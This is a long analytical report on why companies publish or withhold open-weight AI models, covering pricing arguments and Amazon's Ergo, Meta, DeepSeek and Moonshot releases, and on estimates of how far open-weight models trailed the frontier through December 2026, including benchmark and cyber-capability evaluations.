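American companies had meanwhile released more open models, most of them small. Nvidia had built several of its earlier Nemotron models by modifying Llama. In December 2025 it began releasing Nemotron 3, which it pre-trained itself. The first Nemotron 3 model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Nvidia also published much of the training data, which few other developers do. It has since used OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for models rather than software.

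In a September 2026 review, the analyst firm RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models were Chinese. It named Nemotron and Inkling among the few exceptions. Inkling came from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Meta had returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer.

On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and long office tasks. It is close in size to Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and uses 55 billion of them per token. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026) reports that Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, said in an interview that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) adds that customers had told Amazon they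 feared new rules might block Chinese models or make companies disclose that they used them. July's threats were therefore affecting the market in December, although the government was still only considering restrictions.

The licence lets companies modify Ergo and build commercial products on it, but according to ABC Money, it restricts resale by businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Like Meta's limit of 700 million users, this seems aimed at large competitors. A rival cloud company would have trouble selling access to Ergo, while most other businesses could use it freely.

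Amazon's own tests compare Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November. Business Today, in *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*, gives these results:

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 percent | 77.9 percent |
| Average time per task | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost per task | $1.41 | $1.58 |

Ergo scored higher than Kimi on FMR-Bench, a test that Amazon wrote. It trailed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the same test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), an independent comparison, ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models but below Kimi K3.1 Pro, and puts it about six months behind the closed frontier at its release.

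A company worried about a ban could now switch to an American model that was slightly less accurate in Amazon's programming test but cost less. Moving a derivative of a Chinese model would take much more work. Fine-tuning every weight of Ergo at 16 bytes each would need 17.6 terabytes of memory, or 220 H100s, and a training method that worked on Kimi or Qwen might not work as well on Amazon's model.

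## Why a company gives away a model that trails the best

A year before Amazon released Ergo, an analyst asked Matt Garman, the head of its cloud division, about open weights. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he said, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). How much a developer loses by giving a model away depends on what it could have charged for the model and whether it keeps a better one. Meta published its best model in July 2024, when it was close behind the leaders. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept GPT-5 closed.

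### A near-leader publishes its best model

Suppose that all buyers are identical and that running a model costs nothing. The leader's model is worth 100 to each buyer, the near-leader's 80, and the best free model 50. Buyers choose the model with the largest difference between value and price.

If the near-leader isn't selling, a buyer can always take the free model and be 50 better off, so the leader can charge at most 50. If the near-leader sells its model at price p, the limit becomes

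leader's highest price = 100 − max(50, 80 − p)

Publishing the model's weights sets p to zero for good.

| What the near-leader does | Buyer's gain without the leader | Leader's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Does not sell | 50 | 50 |
| Sells at 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Sells at cost (zero) | 80 | 20 |
| Publishes the weights | 80 | 20 |

A near-leader that had kept its model private therefore cuts what the leader can charge each buyer by 30 when it publishes. If it already sold the model at cost, publishing doesn't change the price, but the near-leader can no longer withdraw the offer, as a seller could by raising its price, going bankrupt or accepting a takeover. This applies only to the published model, so if the leader improves to 120 and nobody publishes anything better, the leader can charge 40.

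The leader's model is still 20 better than the near-leader's, so the leader loses income but no capability. The near-leader loses its own lead over everyone who had only the free model. Buyers keep the 30 that the leader used to collect. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, worries that without free models, a few closed developers could turn this gain for buyers into profit. He concedes that faster hardware might make it easier for others to train a good enough model.

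A near-leader loses nothing by publishing its model if it had no sales to lose, but publishing can still harm it later if a recipient improves the model and overtakes it. Rivals do use one another's releases. In December 2025, Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to help train a model code-named Avocado. Meta was expected to launch Avocado in spring 2026, possibly as a closed model, a description that fits Muse Spark.

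### A leader publishes a weaker model

Now suppose that the leader keeps its model worth 100 and publishes another worth 80. A rival sells a model worth 85, and the best free model was worth 50 until then. The effect depends on how much the rival had been charging:

| Rival's price before | Leader's highest price before | Rival's highest price after | Leader's highest price after |
|---|---|---|---|
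| 35 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The release cuts the rival's lead over free models from 35 to 5, while the leader stays 15 ahead of the rival. But the leader loses as much per buyer as the rival does. Each loses 30 if the rival had been charging 35, and nothing if the rival had been selling at cost. If all buyers are identical, the leader therefore gains nothing directly from the release.

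A leading developer can give away a weaker model without losing sales to customers who would never have bought access to its closed one. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server, for example, could run the weaker model itself. The leader may also have other income and hope that the free model will take sales from a rival, leaving the rival less money to train its next model.

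European law gives companies another reason to publish weaker models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that many, and gpt-oss-120b used about half, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a matter of degree. A developer facing such rules can also publish part of a model without meeting the legal definition of open source.

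### What the companies sell

Most companies that publish strong models earn money from products that people use with them. Economists call products used together complements, and when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the idea in the software business in 2002, when he wrote that smart companies try to make their products' complements cheap.

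Meta sells advertising, and in his July 2024 letter Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not its business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. Apple's rules for phone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also hoped that other companies would adopt Llama as a standard, improve it and make it cheaper to run. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. He expected AI to stay so competitive that Meta would lose little by giving away any one model. This is close to the case in the pricing example where the near-leader already sells at cost.

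Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that the company earned money from the computing, storage and other services that users of its free models needed. It also charges for running Qwen on its cloud. If Alibaba could sell a model to one million buyers at $30 each, it would give up $30 million by publishing the model for free. It would still gain overall if publication brought ten million users to its cloud and it made more than $3 in profit from each.

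When Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called open innovation the foundation of AI progress. RedMonk's explanation is that Nvidia, a chipmaker, wants to sell as much hardware as possible and can pay for the models from its margins. Nvidia has little reason to weaken closed developers, which are among its largest customers. RedMonk says IBM's small Granite models help IBM sell consulting and software.

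DeepSeek had no comparable product to promote. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast. He thought a company's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. In his view, DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and doing so made its engineers proud that others followed their work and helped it attract talent. He described open source as more of a cultural practice than a commercial one.

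The Chinese government also pays for some of this work. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion national AI fund, among other sources, helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as part of China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. With such support, a company can keep releasing models without an obvious way to recover its costs.

### Which companies meant to weaken a rival

A release can reduce a rival's income even if the publisher doesn't intend it to. After DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and charged very little for access, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies cut their own prices. Liang said in his interview he had not meant to start a price war and had set the price slightly above DeepSeek's costs.

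When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it said it wanted to build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly". Weakening the closed leaders was part of its plan and could win it customers.

OpenAI's aim changed within months. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the policy was not the company's top priority. A rival's success had prompted the remark, but it was about principle. After OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, he told CNBC that without the release the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this had been a factor in the decision. OpenAI therefore did intend to limit its rivals' influence, but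 mainly that of other open-model developers.

Meta's statements became more combative as it fell behind. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that most other labs were building AI for companies and governments, and that if they led, power would shift from individuals to large institutions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He also defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe, which benefits a company behind the leaders more than the leaders themselves. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open-source AI is important but said that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

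Zuckerberg attacked competitors' income most directly when Meta, a near-leader, set a low price for access to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed rather than open-weight model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that he said other labs' pricing "has very high margins".

| Company | Stated reason | Stated aim of weakening a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Independence from other companies' platforms, a common standard | No, though Zuckerberg noted that closed developers could not afford to do the same |
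| Meta, 2026 | Spreading power more widely | Yes, to keep other labs from leading |
| Mistral | An alternative to a few dominant companies | Yes, closed leaders |
| Alibaba | Demand for its cloud | No |
| DeepSeek | Talent, reputation and a shared technical base | No |
| Nvidia | Progress through open innovation | No |
| OpenAI | Wider access, less reliance on Chinese models | Yes, Chinese open models |

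The companies made these statements for the public, and a company that wanted to hurt a rival might not say so. When a company's statements conflict with its business interests, the interests are better evidence of its motives. Alibaba's and Nvidia's statements are consistent with their interests, since both companies would benefit from more use of AI even if every closed developer prospered.

### A formal model of openness and price

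In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a developer that sells access to its model. In the first period, the developer sets a high or low fee and chooses how open to make the model. A business customer then adapts the model for its own product. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the customer adapts it more and uses it more.

In the second period, a new developer offers a model of equal quality at the low fee. The customer's experience with the first model makes staying cheaper. The first developer's published formats and tools make switching cheaper, because the customer can reuse much of its work. The customer stays if

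k × use in the first period ≥ openness

where k measures how much each unit of use lowers the cost of staying. The developer has three reasonable strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. With the values from one of their illustrations, their formulas give these results:

| Value of k | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.19 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 (the maximum) | Leaves |
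| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

If experience matters little, the developer cannot keep the customer at a reasonable cost, so it publishes everything and charges as much as it can right away. If experience matters somewhat, the developer withholds some material to make switching harder. If it matters a lot, the developer charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the developer has published a great deal.

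A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. At k = 0.25, the developer could not keep the customer under full openness, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's first-period effort would fall from about 5.1 to 3.1. Easier switching later offsets some of this loss, and Xu and colleagues work out when the loss exceeds the benefit.

The analysis assumes that one company controls both openness and the price of access, which is its weakest assumption for downloadable models. Once a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company can run the model and sell access near cost, so Harvest's high fee would not last. A licence that restricts such sales helps the publisher control the price, as Amazon tries to do with Ergo. The analysis also assumes that both developers' models are equally capable, so it is of little help in explaining a release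 that trails the best.

### When withholding delays only some people

The value of keeping a model closed also depends on how soon people could get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this from society's point of view and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions.

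In his model, well-resourced attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld system at a rate of λ per year, and defenders have a rate of their own. Publishing immediately raises the share of a group that has the capability after t years by

increase = e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70. After one year, publication has raised the attackers' share by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50, so withholding would have favored these attackers. But casual attackers with almost no way to find a substitute gain nearly the full 100 points from publication, so the example doesn't show that publication is better overall. In Commey's simulations, each of the four policies was best under some conditions, and how often each was best depended heavily on the range of values he allowed.

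His least realistic assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When Alibaba or Moonshot publishes a strong model, both can download it the same day. He also ranks outcomes by their value to society, whereas a company would count only its own profit and the harm it had to bear itself. Substitutes also affect that profit, since a company cannot charge much for a model once an equally good one is free.

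### Meta closes its best model

In the September 2025 working paper *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster argued that companies open their models as part of the competition for technological leadership. He expected this to remain important and perhaps expand. Meta was already moving the other way. In July, Zuckerberg had written that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

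By December, Mark Zuckerberg was concentrating on models that Meta could sell, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Sing Tao Headline. Managers had told some employees to stop discussing open source and Llama in public while Meta reconsidered its strategy after Llama 4. Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, favoured a closed model.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without its weights. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only three models, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). Meta put it into its own apps and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models.

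Wang gave safety as a reason for not publishing Muse Spark. During development, the model had set off internal alerts, including some about biological risks, and Meta had more ways to reduce such risks in a product than in a published model (Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026)). The Next Web (2026) argued that publishing would have given Meta's technical advances to rivals trying to close a capability gap. The Decoder noted that Meta's enormous spending had to start paying for itself.

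Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, called the company's most advanced model on the market. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, apparently the promised model under another name. Meta said it had built in strong safeguards, but anyone with the weights can try to train them away. The change since April was Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3, which meant that withholding a model of similar ability would have delayed few people and protected little income.

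Three days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept both closed, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). TechCentral.ie reports that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. He expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed that. Meta had adopted the practice of OpenAI and Google, which release some models openly but sell better ones.

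### Chinese companies restrict their largest models

For some time, Alibaba had published most of the Qwen family but offered its strongest models, such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Its licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 limits commercial use, but RedMonk points out that the Max tier had previously been closed, so publishing it even with those limits made it more open than before.

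Moonshot tightened its licence terms with Kimi K3. The licence for Kimi K2 was almost as permissive as the MIT licence, but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. RedMonk reports that K3's licence is more restrictive, and puts the model's cost at roughly half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Moonshot was selling access to K3, so it had income to protect. DeepSeek had loosened its terms in 2025 by adopting the MIT licence.

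RedMonk also found that companies were waiting longer to publish weights after announcing a model or making it available. Chinese developers usually took 10 to 14 days, while American developers often took 100 days or more. During the wait, customers can get the model only from its developer, so the developer can charge more than it could once other companies host the model. Moonshot began selling access to K3 11 days before the date it had set for releasing the weights.

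The evidence that the delay is growing is weaker than it looks. The 96-day delay RedMonk counts for Llama 3.1 matches the time between when Meta first announced the 405-billion-parameter model in April 2024 and when it released the model in July. Meta was still training the model for part of that time. Meta never published Behemoth. Sing Tao Headline reports that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with the model and abandoned it. Neither case shows a company holding back a finished model to sell it first.

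### Closing near the front or closing as costs rise

The closer a company's model is to the frontier, the more revenue the company gives up by releasing it for free. If the best free model is worth 50, a company can charge at most 10 for a model worth 60, but up to 45 for one worth 95. Higher costs also push companies to charge. These two reasons are hard to separate because a company's best model is usually also its most expensive to develop.

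| Model | Position at release | How the developer planned to earn money | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 1 point behind on the ECI | Advertising | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 3 points behind on the ECI | Cheap API, with a hedge fund's support | Published under MIT licence |
| Muse Spark (2026) | Fourth on Artificial Analysis's index | Advertising and, later, API sales | Closed |
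| Kimi K3 (2026) | Close to the best closed models on several tests | API sales | Published with stricter terms |

Llama 3.1 405B and R1 were near the frontier when their developers released the weights, so being near the frontier does not by itself make a company close its models. Neither does a high training cost, since the Llama model was far more expensive to train than R1. Mistral better fits the idea that companies close their models when they are near the frontier. It restricted its top models from February 2024, when it described Mistral Large as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. In December 2025, when it was well behind the leaders, it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

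For Meta, the cost explanation has more support. Its capital spending, most of it on data centres and equipment, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Over the same period it began preparing to sell access to its models. Zuckerberg had said Meta could publish them mainly because it did not sell that access. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the decision to publish would be harder if the model itself became the product, because Meta would be turning its own product into a cheap commodity.

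Most of these decisions depended on whether the company needed to sell the model and whether buyers could already get something similar for free. Meta published Muse Spark Open after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI published gpt-oss when Qwen was probably already better, and Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro in programming, so none of the three companies gave up much potential revenue. Llama 3.1 405B and R1 were better than any free model before them, and Meta and DeepSeek published them because both companies had other sources of money. A company without such a source has less reason to make a similar release, unless a government or an investor is willing to pay for it.

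## How far open-weight models trail the frontier, 2023 to December 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 with test results that put it about two months behind the best American models. A week later the US government published its own tests, which put the same model about eight months behind. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months. Researchers used different tests, compared different models and counted from different dates.

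### Four months or six on Epoch AI's index

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared when the best closed models and the best open-weight models had reached the same scores on its capabilities index. Since January 2023, open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a different procedure. It went through every day from 1 January to 28 May:

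1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. It drew a random sample from all its benchmark results, in which some results appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score. It repeated this many times.
3. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5 percent of the samples.
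4. It counted the days since such a leader last held first place.

The average lag was four months under the 5 percent rule. That rule is lenient, because an open-weight model can count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average rose to six months.

Kimi K2.5 shows how much the rule can matter. It came out on 27 January 2026 with a best estimate of 148.2, a level GPT-5 had passed on 7 August 2025 with 150.0. By the strict comparison, Kimi was 173 days behind. If Kimi were to beat GPT-5 in 20 percent of the samples but the next leader, Gemini 3 Pro, in only 2 percent, the lenient rule would count from 18 November, when Gemini took the lead, and the lag would be 70 days.

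The average score gap for the first five months of 2026 was 8 points, which fits the strict figure better. Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months of progress

Epoch AI described the gap as slightly larger than in its previous estimate. But the interval around the earlier estimate already included four months, and Epoch had since changed its procedure, so the difference between the two averages is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind.

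### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in government tests

The government's tests of V4 Pro came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department. It combined the results using an approach based on item response theory. Examiners developed this theory to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that

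chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then looks for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent.

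V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests that DeepSeek had reported, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The individual results show where the difference came from:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
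| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on mathematics and science, but 14 to 17 points lower on the last three tests. DeepSeek's report included none of those three. PortBench is CAISI's own non-public test, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 problems. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not select them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

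Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

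The type of task, as well as the secrecy of test problems, may help explain these differences. Chinese open-weight models seem to do better on questions with short answers than on long tasks in which a model has to use tools and correct its mistakes. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93.1 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 91.8 for GPT-5. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2 percent, compared with 66.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

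### Public and private benchmarks

A larger comparison from the spring of 2026 separated public benchmarks from private ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview first did, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months. The comparison covered 9 public and 8 private benchmarks and produced about 110 usable gaps.

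Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no tests, so their agreement is some evidence for the trend.

The private figure may be too high. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and companies whose models took the ARC tests had received the problems through their APIs. If either kind of access helped closed models, those models passed marks earlier than they should have. Most benchmarks also hadn't been run on every important model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have passed a mark first, and they overruled some of its exclusions.

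In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar result from a test of how well models reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months, and the best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

### Did Llama 3.1 or R1 come closer?

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open weights. The last column of the table names that closed model.

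| Model | Weights published | Days behind | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 | Claude Fable 5 |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo scored 323, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

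In Raschka's series, Llama 3.1 came closer to the frontier than R1 did, but the 17 benchmarks show the smallest gap around R1. Both count 130 days from o1-preview to R1. They differ on Llama, probably because Raschka's series compares whole models, while the benchmark method measures the gap for each score threshold separately. GPT-4 passed 85 percent on MMLU in March 2023. If Llama 3.1 was the first open-weight model to do so, the gap for that threshold is 16 months, even though Llama's overall score matched that of a model released ten weeks earlier. Closed models had improved little between GPT-4 and the summer of 2024, so Llama still had many old thresholds to pass.

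The measured lag also depends on the index. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B and R1 were each only about a month behind the first closed model with a higher best estimate, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Llama and the full o1 for R1. The Progress Index scores o1-preview at least as high as R1, while the ECI scores it several points below R1. This difference makes R1's lag more than three months longer on the Progress Index.

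*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page with data up to 17 June, applied the same kind of count to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It covered the 23 open-weight models that outscored all earlier open-weight models when they were released. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, fell to 2.2 months with V4 Pro and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. This suggests that open-weight models were catching up, the opposite of the trend on the 17 benchmarks.

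The high starting point is doubtful. The index scores old models on today's hard tests, where they all do badly, so small differences can change their order. It rates V3 equal to Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On the ECI, V3 scores higher than any closed model released before the early o1 models of September 2024, which would make its lag three and a half months. V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests but not with CAISI's.

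### Catching up with the first model of an era

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three periods and used different tests for each. They then measured how long open-weight models took to pass the first important closed model of the period:

| Period | Closed model | First open-weight model to pass it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
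| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first time in the table is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time halves from one period to the next.

This pattern is based on only three observations, and the first depends heavily on the choice of tests. Mixtral had already matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU and Chatbot Arena in December 2023, so on those measures the first catch-up took nine months, about as long as the second. The third depends on which model is used as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues started from Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests they chose, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

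### Cybersecurity

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks required general technical knowledge, and the hardest would need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

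The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model in cybersecurity even when it was released.

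AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model that stops halfway may lack a particular security skill, or it may lose track of a long plan. Across both kinds of test combined, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier.

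The lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run today's best attacking model without restrictions. GLM-5.2 had matched models older than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When AISI tested those two newer models in April 2026, it found some of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI warned that its GLM-5.2 result did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

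Kimi K3 did not make it in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but the scores were far apart:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, percent | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |

The exact ExploitBench averages come from The Decoder. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. The institutes switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these tests. Ordinary customers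 get versions that refuse more, so the gap in what criminals can use may be smaller.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and reported that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on it. In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

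### Why the estimates differ

In a December 2025 report, before most of these tests, AISI used other organisations' data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. The table lists that estimate with the later ones and Epoch AI's from October 2025.

| Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| December 2025 | AISI: other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
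| Spring 2026 | Marks passed on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| May 2026 | CAISI: item response theory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months, or 2 on DeepSeek's own tests |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: ECI, daily average since January | 4 months, or 6 by best estimates |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 months |
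| July 2026 | CAISI: item response theory, GLM-5.2 | 6 months, or 4 on cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI: cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI: cyber tests of Kimi K3 | Not estimated |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues: time to pass the first strong agents | 4.8 or 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI: cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
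| December 2026 | Raschka: Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| December 2026 | Raschka: Progress Index, Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

The shortest estimates of the lag in 2026 come from general indexes and developers' own results, which rely heavily on public tests. A developer can leave a public benchmark's problems in its training text or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models' scores tend to drop more than closed models' on private tests. Companies with many paying customers also learn from real use, so open-weight models may lag further in everyday work than on any benchmark.

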